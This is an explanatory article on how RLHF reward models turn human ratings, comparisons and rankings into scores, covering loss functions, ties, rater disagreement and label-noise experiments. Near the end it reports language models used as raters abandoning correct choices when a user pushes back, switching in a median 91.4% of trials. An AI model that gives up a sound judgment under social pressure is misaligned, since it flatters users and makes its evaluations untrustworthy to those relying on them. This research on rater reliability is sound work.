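# How human raters and reward models interpret ratings differently

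## How a human rating becomes a reward score

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number representing how good the response is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers fit the reward model to ratings from human annotators, often paid contractors, who read and rate responses.

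Raters score a single response on a short scale (a Likert rating), choose the better of two responses (a pairwise comparison), or put several in order (a ranking). Each format needs its own loss function, a formula that measures how badly the model's current scores fit the raters' judgments. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss. Each loss function is based on an assumption about what the rater meant. A rater who gives a response 6 out of 7 might mean that it is nearly perfect or that it is about what they expect from a chatbot, but the formula receives a 6 in both cases. When the rater's meaning differs from the assumed one, there is a mismatch. It is hard to tell how often this happens and how much it damages the learned scores.

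Pairwise comparisons are the most common format in current practice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the Bradley–Terry loss, which is computed on pairs, as the most common objective for reward models. Lambert, in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that developers usually train on relative judgments and often keep ratings only as extra information. Ratings are still used, though. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators at a data vendor both rate and compare the same responses, so readers can use their dataset to compare two of the formats directly.

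### One prompt, three responses

Suppose a user asks why the leaves on a basil plant are turning yellow. Response A says in two sentences that the likely cause is too much water and that the user should let the soil dry out. Response B is warm, a page long, and lists eight possible causes, one of them wrong. Response C suggests asking at a garden centre. The example is invented, but the interfaces in the table below are based on real ones.

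| Format | What the annotator sees | What the dataset keeps | What the loss uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | The prompt and a response, with a scale from 1 to 7 | A: 6, B: 6, C: 3 | The squared distance between each score and its rating |
| Pairwise comparison | The prompt and two responses, with buttons for the better one and sometimes for "slightly" or "much" better | A slightly better than B; A much better than C; B better than C | The probability of each choice, given the gap between two scores |
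| Ranking | The prompt and all three responses, to put in order | A, then B, then C | Three separate pairs, or the probability of the whole order |

Start with the ratings. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, used a scale from 1 to 7 and told annotators to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness along with their own judgment. (They trained their reward models on marks from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, because they had too few human ones, but the formulas are the same whoever supplies the marks.) They first squeeze each rating $a$ into the range from 0 to 1. The obvious way to do this is $a' = (a-1)/6$, which turns the 6s for A and B into 0.83 and the 3 for C into 0.33. The loss for one response is then

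$$L_{\text{rating}} = \big(\sigma(f(x,y)) - a'\big)^2, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $f(x,y)$ is the model's raw score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss reaches zero for A when the raw score is about 1.6, and for C when it is about −0.7. A rating of 7 is a slightly odd case, since its target is exactly 1 and $\sigma$ never gets there, so the loss keeps pushing the raw score upwards. Wang and colleagues do without the squashing and fit the model's output directly to a five-point helpfulness rating coded from 0 to 4.

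With pairwise comparisons the model never sees a target for any single response. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952 that the chance of choosing one item over another depends only on the difference between their hidden scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad L_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the reward model currently gives A a score of 1.0, B a score of 0.5 and C a score of −1.0, the formula predicts a 62% chance that a rater will choose A over B. The loss is 0.47 if the rater chooses A and 0.97 if the rater chooses B. When the rater chooses B, training pushes the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other. For A against C, the gap is 2.0, the predicted chance of choosing A is 88%, and the loss if the rater chooses A is only 0.13.

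This formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to all three scores leaves every loss unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine how a score of 1.0 on a basil question compares with a 1.0 on a tax question.

The gap reflects how often raters agree and does not directly measure how strongly they feel. If 75 of 100 raters choose A over B, the total loss is lowest where $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = 0.75$, a gap of about 1.1. The gap is the same whether those 75 raters thought A was slightly better or much better.

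### Degrees of preference and whole rankings

That limitation explains why many interfaces also ask how much better the chosen response is. For *Llama 2*, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023, annotators had to choose one of two responses and then mark the choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a loss with an added margin $m$, larger for stronger preferences:

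$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

Wang and colleagues tested this loss with three margins: 1 for slightly better, 2 for better, and 3 for much better. If the rater marks A as much better than C, the loss at their current gap of 2.0 rises from 0.13 to 1.31, and the gap has to grow to 5.0 to bring the loss back to 0.13. The margin therefore converts the rater's strength of preference into a distance on the reward scale. Wang and colleagues also proposed a gentler variant, scaled Bradley–Terry, which multiplies the ordinary loss by $m$. A "much better" rating then counts as three identical comparisons, without requiring any particular distance between the scores.

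It is not entirely clear that any of this helps. According to *Llama 2*, the margin can improve the accuracy of the helpfulness model, mostly on pairs that are easy to tell apart. Meta removed it a year later because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the improvements diminished with more data. In Wang and colleagues' own comparison on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks, the plain loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5, the scaled loss scored 92.7, and a model fitted only to the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0. Training that ratings model further with the scaled loss raised its score to 93.7. These differences are small, and the benchmark checks only whether the better of two responses gets the higher score, so a model could get the order right and the gaps between scores badly wrong without losing a point. The scaled loss is still in use. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025),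 which presents a later dataset in the same Nvidia series, uses it to train conventional reward models. The paper also covers generative reward models, which write a critique of a response before scoring it.

Rankings go back to the early days of RLHF for chatbots. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt, as a university lecture, *COSI 230B 2025 Lecture 18 Preference Annotation RLHF* (2025), recounts. The usual treatment splits a ranking of $K$ responses into all its pairs and averages the Bradley–Terry loss over them:

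$$L_{\text{ranking}} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{i \succ j} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

Ranking three responses gives three pairs, ranking four gives six, and ranking nine gives thirty-six. These pairs are not independent, because a rater who ranks A above B and B above C cannot rank C above A. The formula treats them as independent anyway, so with the scores above, it assigns about 12% of the probability to circular results that no ranking can produce.

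The Plackett–Luce model avoids this by treating a ranking as a series of picks, first the best of all, then the best of what remains:

$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}} \cdot \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}}$$

For the basil responses, this gives 0.57 times 0.82, or 0.47, while multiplying the three pairwise probabilities gives 0.45. With three responses, the choice of method hardly changes the predicted probability, though the number of pairs grows quickly as rankings get longer.

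Some rankings include comparisons that raters may not have made. For *Llama 3*, annotators sometimes edited the response they had just chosen, and Meta then ranked the edited version first, the chosen response second, and the rejected response last. The procedure sets this order, which is probably right most of the time but assumes that an edit always improves the text.

### What happens to ties

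A and B both got a 6 in the ratings. Squared error gives both responses the same target, so training pulls their scores together. But Wang and colleagues point out that two responses can both get a 3 for helpfulness even when one is preferable, because a five-point scale is too coarse to record small differences.

The pairwise loss requires a winner and a loser, so developers have to decide how to handle ties, and they do so in different ways. Bansal and colleagues offered raters an "equal" button, then deleted every pair marked equal because, they argued, a model cannot learn from such pairs under this objective. That is true of the loss as they wrote it, but deleting ties discards evidence that two responses deserve the same score. A tie can instead be entered as half a win for each side, which makes the loss lowest when the two scores are equal. Statisticians have also long had extensions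 of Bradley–Terry that give ties their own probability.

Other teams leave out the tie option. Lambert shows a five-point comparative scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, from early work at Anthropic, with no midpoint. Anthropic's team then reduced the eight points to a win or loss for training. Wang and colleagues also omitted a tie option, to discourage noncommittal answers, but let annotators mark pairs where neither response was valid. Combining the ratings still produced ties. Three to five people judged each pair, and the team coded their answers from −3 (Response 1 much better) to 3 (Response 2 much better), averaged the three most similar answers and rounded the result. Answers of −1, −1 and 1, for example, round to zero. The team excluded the 22% of samples that rounded to zero because it considered them too uncertain to train on. Under Bradley–Terry, however,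 a two-to-one vote is still useful information because it implies a modest gap of about 0.7 between the responses' scores.

*Llama 3* goes further and discards all comparisons rated below "better", so the reward model is not trained on pairs marked "slightly better" or "marginally better". Results in *Llama 2* suggest a reason for doing this. On held-out helpfulness comparisons, the older model's helpfulness reward model agreed with the human choice in 80.7% of pairs marked significantly better, but in 54.7% of those marked negligibly better or unsure, where chance agreement would be 50%.

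### What each method assumes

Using squared error on ratings assumes that the steps of the scale are equal. Suppose one rater gives response A a 7 and another gives it a 5. The loss is lowest at 6, as if both had rated it 6, which is right only if the step from 5 to 6 is worth as much as the step from 6 to 7. For a rater who saves the 7 for flawless answers, the last step is much bigger. Another class of models avoids this assumption by giving each rater separate thresholds between the categories. Plain pairwise choices do not need equal steps, but the margin and scaled losses do, because coding the degrees of preference as 1, 2 and 3 makes "much better" worth three times as much as "slightly better".

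Ratings also need a scale that all raters share, because a 4 from a harsh rater and a 4 from a generous one enter the loss as the same number. Comparisons avoid this problem, since a harsh rater who would give A a 4 and B a 3 chooses A, just as a generous one would. But the Bradley–Terry formula still uses a single curve for everyone, which assumes that all raters turn a given difference in quality into a choice equally reliably. A statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), stresses that annotators differ in reliability, and treats the choice of annotator for each comparison as part of the design of the experiment.

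All three formats, at least when they produce one score, assume that every mark measures the same single quality. But "better" can refer to many qualities, and *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's book, describes preferences as multidimensional and squashed into one number. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 conference paper, tested how much this hides by using other reward models to rescore 500 random pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset whose marks came from GPT-4 rather than people. Two general-purpose models matched the stored order in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, while a model trained on safety data matched it in 45.2%, a little below chance. So the labels contain a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety that "chosen" and "rejected" don't show. Some developers separate the qualities. Meta, for example, trained one reward model for helpfulness and another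 for safety, with separate guidelines for each.

The next assumption is that there is a stable preference to measure. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual model, in which one response has a fixed probability of beating another and disagreement between raters is noise around it. Developers act on this assumption when they clean their data. In Wang and colleagues' dataset, agreement between raters was 0.489 for the raw marks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.843 after they kept only the three most similar marks per pair and dropped pairs with a wide spread, and to 0.878 after they removed the near-ties. This filtering is sensible if disagreement is noise, but if some of it reflects differences in what people want, the final figure is more a product of the filtering than a measure of how much raters agree.

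Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the assumption holds well enough if annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, already have lasting views, and use an interface that does not distort those views. They accept that many RLHF tasks plausibly meet these conditions, particularly where one response is clearly better. They worry about value judgments, such as whether an answer on a political topic is neutral.

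The last assumption is that a rating describes one response on its own, regardless of the other options shown. But Wang and colleagues' annotators saw both responses while rating each, so their ratings may already be partly comparisons. Conversely, a comparison doesn't show that the chosen answer is good on its own. Lambert notes that it is often only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

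The Plackett–Luce model assumes that the odds between A and B stay the same when another response joins them. If A and B have equal scores, each has a one-half chance of ranking first. If a lightly reworded copy of B with the same score joins them, the model gives each of the three a one-third chance. But a rater who first chooses between short and long answers, and then between the long ones, would still put A, the short answer, first half the time.

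### Four causes of the same mark

In the basil plant example, if one rater chooses B although nearly everyone else chose A, the dataset gains one row with B as the chosen response. At least four different events could have produced that row, and only one of them is a mismatch.

The rater may have read the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A rater who takes it to mean supportive will choose B for its warm tone, and might still agree that A contains better advice. This is a mismatch because the rater has sincerely and accurately answered a different question from the one the developers had in mind.

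The rater may instead have preferred A and carelessly clicked on the wrong side, a mistake they would correct at once if anyone pointed it out.

The rater may also have had no settled view, found both answers acceptable, and picked B because it came last. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of psychology research in which people form preferences on the spot, and may choose one option in a direct comparison yet rate the other higher. Order effects like this are hard to identify in real data. In Wang and colleagues' dataset, annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. This might be because people favour whatever they read last, or because stronger models happened to write more of the second responses. The helpfulness ratings favour Response 2 by a similar margin (39.3% against 33.9%), which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

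Finally, a rater may understand the question and hold a firm view, but have different priorities from other raters. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired, has trouble concentrating and asks for health advice. The answer should be accurate, refer the user to experts and reduce the user's anxiety. One response sends the user straight to a doctor and mentions a brain tumour, while another says that all is well and recommends sleep. Annotators who rank the three principles differently will prefer different responses without any of them having made an error.

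Asking the same rater again can distinguish some of these causes. A slip should not recur, and an unstable preference will change fairly often. A misreading or a difference of values will produce the same answer again, and Ghafouri and colleagues state that consistency checks alone cannot expose a rater who reliably applies the wrong meaning. Clarifying the instruction could help tell these two apart, because a rater who had misread it should then change the answer, while a rater with different values should not.

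The distinction matters because the remedies conflict. Developers should correct or discount a slip, and rewrite the question after a misreading. An unstable preference can still be useful for training. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that if an annotator picks A in 75% of contexts, training on that as a weak preference is defensible, as long as the variation doesn't come from wording or screen position. A real difference of values requires a decision about whose values count. Developers sometimes make that decision by deleting data. Meta left out of *Llama 2*'s safety data every pair in which the annotator chose an unsafe response over a safe one, because it believed that people also prefer safer responses. Some of those choices may have been slips and others considered judgments, but nobody can tell which from the remaining data.

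### What developers disclose

An outsider would need to read the annotators' instructions to judge which of these causes is likely, but most commercial models' instructions are not available. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and reports that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. For the latest systems, even the balance between human ratings and ratings from other AI models is unknown. The instructions OpenAI released for InstructGPT remain a popular public example, though they are now several years old. Wang and colleagues published their comparison guidelines, with examples, in an appendix.

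Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, an undated sample from a data vendor, tell annotators to rank outputs on helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order. An annotator who ranks a helpful but risky answer first is following these guidelines correctly. The same ranking would be a mistake under guidelines with the reverse order, but the stored data would look identical.

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is in large part survey research, because developers elicit, filter and combine human judgments, and that it should meet the same standards. They find current practice weak by those standards, because it is often unclear whether the questions measure what they are meant to measure (construct validity), which population the raters represent, and how to combine and interpret the answers. They also see RLHF as content moderation, since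 the instructions tell raters in advance what good behaviour is and so determine what a model may say. A rater who follows the guidelines faithfully is therefore partly reporting the developer's view, not just their own preference. The paper bases its claims about disclosure on a critical reading of OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onwards. It concludes that developers currently disclose too little about RLHF for outsiders to evaluate how deployed systems handle a plurality of values. Outsiders cannot learn from public documents how carefully a company checks its questions in private, and OpenAI is only one company. But an auditor would need the details they find lacking, above all how a developer selects and instructs its raters, to tell a misread question from an honest disagreement.

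## What misread ratings do to a reward model

Developers can rarely find out what a rater meant by a rating, but they can calculate how the reward scores change if that meaning differs from the one built into the loss function. Some misreadings only shrink the gaps between scores, while others give the wrong response the highest score. The calculation starts with a model of how a person chooses a rating.

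### Ratings as thresholds

In the latent-threshold model, a rater has a private, continuous sense of how good a response is, and a set of thresholds that divide that sense into rating categories. The rater gives a 4 when their private judgment falls between the threshold separating 3 from 4 and the one separating 4 from 5. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) traces the model to the political scientists McKelvey and Zavoina, who developed it in 1975 to study how Congress voted on the 1965 Medicare bill.

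A scale with $K$ categories needs $K-1$ thresholds, written $\tau_1 < \tau_2 < \dots < \tau_{K-1}$. If $\tilde{Y}$ is the private judgment and $Y$ the rating, then

$$Y = k \ \text{ when } \ \tau_{k-1} < \tilde{Y} \le \tau_k, \qquad P(Y = k) = F(\tau_k - \mu) - F(\tau_{k-1} - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average private judgment of the response, and $F$ is the distribution of judgments around that average, usually normal or logistic. The lowest category has no lower threshold, and the highest has no upper one.

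*Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) gives an example of working back from ratings to thresholds. If 10% of raters give a 1, and private judgments follow a standard normal curve, the first threshold is at −1.28, because 10% of the curve lies below that point. If another 15% give a 2, the second threshold is at −0.67. If a second response is better by 0.5 on the private scale and the thresholds stay the same, about 4% of raters should give it a 1 and about 8% a 2. Statistical software starts from the ratings and estimates the thresholds and the difference in quality together.

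The model doesn't require evenly spaced thresholds, so it can accommodate a rater who saves the top mark for flawless answers. Syiem and Velloso stress that the numbers only record an order, so a researcher could relabel the five categories 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 without losing any information. But a squared-error loss does arithmetic on the labels, so it would give quite different results with the new ones. Researchers outside machine learning also treat the steps between categories as equal. Syiem and Velloso examined 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human–computer interaction and found that 319 of 527 statistical tests on ordered categories did so.

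### When an average reverses

Suppose two raters score two responses, A and B, from 1 to 5. Both give A a 3, but one gives B a 1 and the other gives it a 4. A's average is 3 and B's is 2.5, so a reward model trained with squared error learns to score A higher.

Suppose, though, that the five categories are worth 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 to these raters, because they think a good answer is much better than an acceptable one. A is worth 3 to each of them. B is worth 1 to the first and 6 to the second, an average of 3.5. B now leads by half a point, although neither rater has changed a rating.

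Changing the spacing between rating categories can reverse the order of A and B only if A does better at one cutoff and B does better at another. Here, everyone gives A at least a 2 but only half give B at least a 2, while half give B at least a 4 and nobody gives A that much.

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measure how unevenly a scale's categories are spaced, from 0 when all the gaps are equal to 1 when a single gap takes up the whole scale. By their formula, A's lead disappears at 0.174, with categories worth roughly 1, 1.7, 2.45, 3.9 and 5. The 1-2-3-6-7 scale scores 0.33. Their survey respondents coincidentally also averaged 0.174, on an 11-point question about life satisfaction. So the reversal doesn't need an especially strange rater, but it does need the wide gap to fall between 3 and 4.

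Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced 73 economics papers on wellbeing, with more than 28,000 regression coefficients, and found that respacing the rating categories in some plausible way could reverse the sign of about 25% of results. The share rose to about 60% when they allowed any spacing that kept the categories in order. These are worst-case figures, because the method searches for any spacing that reverses the sign, and precisely estimated results were much harder to reverse. Respacing changed the relative sizes of effects more easily than their signs.

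Reward models probably also misjudge the sizes of the gaps between ratings. A developer who only uses the scores to pick the better of two answers just needs the order to be right, but reinforcement learning also uses the sizes of the gaps. If the reward overstates the step from 4 to 5 and understates the step from 2 to 3, training will put too much weight on polishing good answers and too little on fixing bad ones.

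Replacing squared error with a threshold model reduces this problem but does not remove it. The usual version assumes that a better response shifts everyone's private judgments by the same amount and leaves their spread unchanged. In the example, raters agree about A and disagree sharply about B, so the assumption looks doubtful. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* notes that threshold models have much the same problem as ordinary averages when researchers compare means. Methods that estimate separate thresholds for each rater address a different part of the problem, which is that some raters are simply harsher than others.

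Comparisons avoid the question of how far apart the points on a rating scale are, but they also leave out how strongly each rater prefers one response. Here the first rater prefers A and the second prefers B, so the fitted reward gap between A and B is zero.

### What deleted ties do to the gap

If the developer deletes ties, the reward model cannot distinguish two responses that most raters found equally good from two that divided them. Suppose that of 100 raters comparing responses A and B, 25 choose A, 15 choose B and 60 press "equal". Without the ties, A has won 25 of 40 comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by ln(25/15), or about 0.51. The difference would be the same if 62.5% of raters had chosen A, 37.5% had chosen B and nobody had pressed "equal".

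A developer can count each tie as half a win for each side, which gives A 55 wins and B 45. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) does this in its mathematical treatment of preferences. A developer can also apply the threshold model to the comparison itself, with "equal" as a middle category that raters use when the difference they feel is too small to matter.

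| Treatment of ties | Gap with 25 for A, 15 for B, 60 ties | Gap with 62.5% for A, 37.5% for B, no ties |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Count each as half a win | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Treat "equal" as a middle category | 0.32 | 0.51 |

Deleting ties can also make a weak preference look stronger than a clear one. A third pair that splits 60 to 40 without ties gets a gap of only 0.41. Training would therefore push the language model harder towards whatever distinguishes A from B than towards whatever distinguishes the third pair, even though three-fifths of raters considered the difference between A and B unimportant.

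Whether to delete ties depends on what raters meant by pressing "equal". If most of the 60 pressed it to finish quickly, their ratings tell the developer nothing about the responses. Deleting the ties is still defensible in that case, because the other 40 choices are the best evidence available.

### Raters who use different criteria

Raters can use the scale and the buttons as intended and still interpret "helpful" differently, and the dataset rarely records which interpretation they used. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this missing information "hidden context". The term covers anything that affects a rater's choice but does not reach the reward model, including who the rater is and which instructions they followed.

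Bradley–Terry training on pooled comparisons provably ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. In an election, a candidate's Borda count is the number of rivals each voter ranks below them, added up over all voters. For a response, it is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

This follows from the loss function. When the loss is at its minimum, the number of wins the model predicts for each response, added up over all its opponents, equals the number it actually had (ignoring the small penalty developers sometimes add to keep scores near zero). Since a higher score always means more predicted wins, the response with more actual wins must get the higher score, regardless of which raters those wins came from.

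For example, suppose 60% of raters judge the basil plant responses by accuracy. They rank A first, which is short and correct, then B, which is long and has one mistake, then C, which only suggests a garden centre. The other 40% judge by warmth. They rank B first, then C, and put A last because it seems curt.

| Response | Raters who prefer it | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 0.60 | 0.00 |
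| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 0.20 | −1.24 |

B gets the highest score, even though the same majority prefers A to both B and C. The fitted model predicts that 42% of raters would choose A over B, but 60% did. B wins because nobody ranks it last. Without C, A would have scored 0.41 higher than B, so the winner depends partly on which poor answers the developer happened to include in the comparison set.

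The accuracy raters could make A win by lying. If they all ranked C above B, B's count would fall to 0.40, C's would rise to 0.50, and A would win with 0.60. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have an incentive to lie like this whenever a developer pools their choices, so some mismatches may be deliberate.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each response any score. Many real datasets have only one pair per prompt, and a neural network's scores for one prompt are affected by what it learns from others. The Borda count is therefore better treated as a general tendency of training than as an exact prediction for a particular prompt.

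Pooling also hides how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the information wastes the time of 80% of users, a loss of 1 point each, and benefits the other 20% by 10 points each. The average benefit is 1.2 points per user, but four in five comparisons go against including the information, so the reward model learns to favour answers that leave it out.

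Squared error on ratings would get this case right, because it converges on the average value across raters. But this works only if raters share a scale whose steps represent equal differences in value, and that assumption fails in the 1-2-3-6-7 example. So a developer has to choose between ratings, which distort how strongly people feel, and comparisons, which leave that information out. A better algorithm can't recover it from the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that any method that learns one score per response from comparisons will, in some cases, order the responses differently from their average value, even with unlimited data. They also caution that the average can give too much influence to a few people with extreme preferences.

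Some hidden context is harmless. If each response's value varies randomly around its average, independently and in the same way for every response, Bradley–Terry training still ranks the responses by their averages (under mild conditions on the shape of the noise). Hidden context causes problems when it favours some kinds of response over others.

### Learning a spread of scores

Their proposed remedy is distributional preference learning, in which the reward model estimates a range of scores for each response in place of a single number. In the simpler version it outputs an average $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the loss when a rater prefers response $a$ to response $b$ is

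$$L = -\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. If raters keep disagreeing about a type of response, the model can lower its loss by giving that type a wide spread. A second version divides the range into evenly spaced values and estimates a probability for each. Neither is meant to measure uncertainty from a shortage of data, and the spread would remain with unlimited comparisons.

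Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters chose the more helpful response in half of its comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half, so the researchers knew which criterion applied and could hide it from the model. They measured how much of the variation in scores the responses' text explained, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the simpler version, the figure was 0.89 on the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 on the harmlessness data alone, and 0.53 on the two combined. For the second version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both cases, the drop on the combined data shows that it mixes criteria, without anyone having to label them.

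They also collected jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and paired a safe response with a harmful one for each. An ordinary reward model trained on the helpfulness data scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs. Training on the harmlessness data reduced this to 3.7%, but that model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The model trained on both datasets scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of pairs.

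With an estimated spread alone, the two distributional models had higher rates, at 30.5% and 32.1%. The rates fell when the models ranked responses by a pessimistic score, the point that only 1% of a response's estimated distribution falls below. Suppose a safe refusal has an average of 0 and a spread of 0.5, and a harmful answer has an average of 1 and a spread of 2. The harmful answer has the higher average but the lower pessimistic score, about −3.7 compared with −1.2 for the refusal. With this rule, the rates were 20.3% and 13.4%. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.4% and 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

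The rule works here because the disputed responses are the harmful ones. But a response can also have a wide spread because it matters a great deal to a minority, as information about Pell Grants would. A pessimistic score would penalize that response even more than ordinary training does. The spread shows a developer where raters disagree, but someone still has to read the examples to find out why. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend reading them, and leave open when the estimated spreads are accurate.

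### Swapped choices that raters did not notice

These results are mostly mathematical. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports experiments, one on people and others on reward models. The experiment on people borrows from research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has switched the option they chose. In the original 2005 study, participants chose between photographs of faces and missed about 87% of the switches.

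Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person chose the better response in 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. On half of the trials, they then gave a written reason on a second page, which showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." On four of those trials per person, the response shown was the one they had rejected. The page did not show the other response or indicate whether the one shown had been option A or B.

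Participants objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91% went unnoticed, or at least unmentioned. Eleven people caught at least one swap. Another nine did not object during the task but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Some of them may have thought it was a fault in the website.

Wu swapped the response after the participant had chosen, so the original click was still a correct record of the choice, and this figure is not an error rate for preference data. The written reasons suggest that many people who missed the switch had a good reason for their first choice. In 69 of the 200 swapped trials, the explanation matched the response the person had originally chosen, although the other one was on the screen. In 42 trials it matched the substituted response, and in 71 it was too vague to tell ("Good response. I like it"). Language models sorted the explanations first,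 and Wu checked the results by hand.

The experiment shows that asking raters to explain or confirm a choice is a poor way to catch recording errors, at least when they see only one response. Wu acknowledges that professional annotation tools often keep both responses on the screen. The participants' own choices may be more informative about label quality, since they agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, though some of that disagreement could come from different priorities rather than labeling errors.

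Wu also ran a version of the test on 15 language models from 2024 and 2025, since developers often use such models in place of human raters. After a model had chosen a response and explained why, Wu calmly thanked it for choosing the other one. Nine of the models accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. Several relied on their earlier explanation to catch the error. When Wu had DeepSeek-R1 give only its choice, without reasons, it accepted the false statement in 51.7% of trials, up from 1.5%. When Wu instead stated the model's choice correctly but openly disagreed and urged it to reconsider, the median model switched in 91.4% of trials.

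### Training on reversed labels

Wu tested how wrong labels affect a reward model by reversing the labels on a random share of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. Wu then trained two models on the altered data, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion), both small compared with commercial reward models. Wu measured each model's reward margin, the average difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, on 8,552 test pairs with their original labels.

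The margin halved when 16.3% of labels were reversed for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, barely changed. DeBERTa lost 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. Accuracy fell to chance only at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

The Bradley–Terry formula predicts this pattern. If 90% of raters prefer A to B, the reward gap is 2.2. Reversing 10% of all labels at random lowers the 90% to 82% and the gap to 1.5, but A stays ahead, as it would at any reversal rate below 50%. The gap halves when about 19% of labels are reversed on this pair, or about 25% on a nearly even pair. Wu's two estimates lie on either side of that range, perhaps because a network trained for one pass over the data doesn't reach the exact minimum of the loss.

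Shrinking every margin uniformly does only mild damage. RLHF normally balances the reward against a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, and halving every gap has the same effect as doubling the penalty, which developers can adjust. But the margins in Wu's models did not shrink uniformly. With 10% of labels reversed, DeBERTa ranked about 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on clean labels, although its accuracy dropped by less than one point. Almost as many pairs must have gone from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The models also came to rely more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed.

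To see how this might affect a chatbot, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the best. The clean model judged the picks, so the results measure agreement with that model rather than with human opinion. The clean model's own picks scored 0.335 higher than a random answer. This advantage shrank for models trained with more reversed labels and vanished when half the labels were reversed. Even then, the scores that the damaged model gave its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen what looked like steady improvement.

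With 30% of labels reversed, the harm depended on which pairs were chosen. Reversing the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing those with the largest margins left most of it intact. Wu suggests that close calls contribute most to what a reward model learns. The result is slightly puzzling, because reversing a pair that the model scores far apart produces a large loss and should push the model strongly in the wrong direction. If it holds up on other datasets, it is bad news, since raters are most likely to make mistakes on close calls.

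Even targeted reversals imitate misreading poorly. Suppose that 54% of raters who understand the question prefer a short answer to a long one. If random slips reverse 10% of all choices, the short answer still wins 53.2% of comparisons. If instead 10% of raters think the question is about thoroughness and always choose the long answer, the short one wins only 48.6%. Random slips would have to reverse 50% of choices to eliminate the short answer's lead. More data reduces the effect of random slips, but when raters misread the question, it makes the model more certain of the wrong answer.

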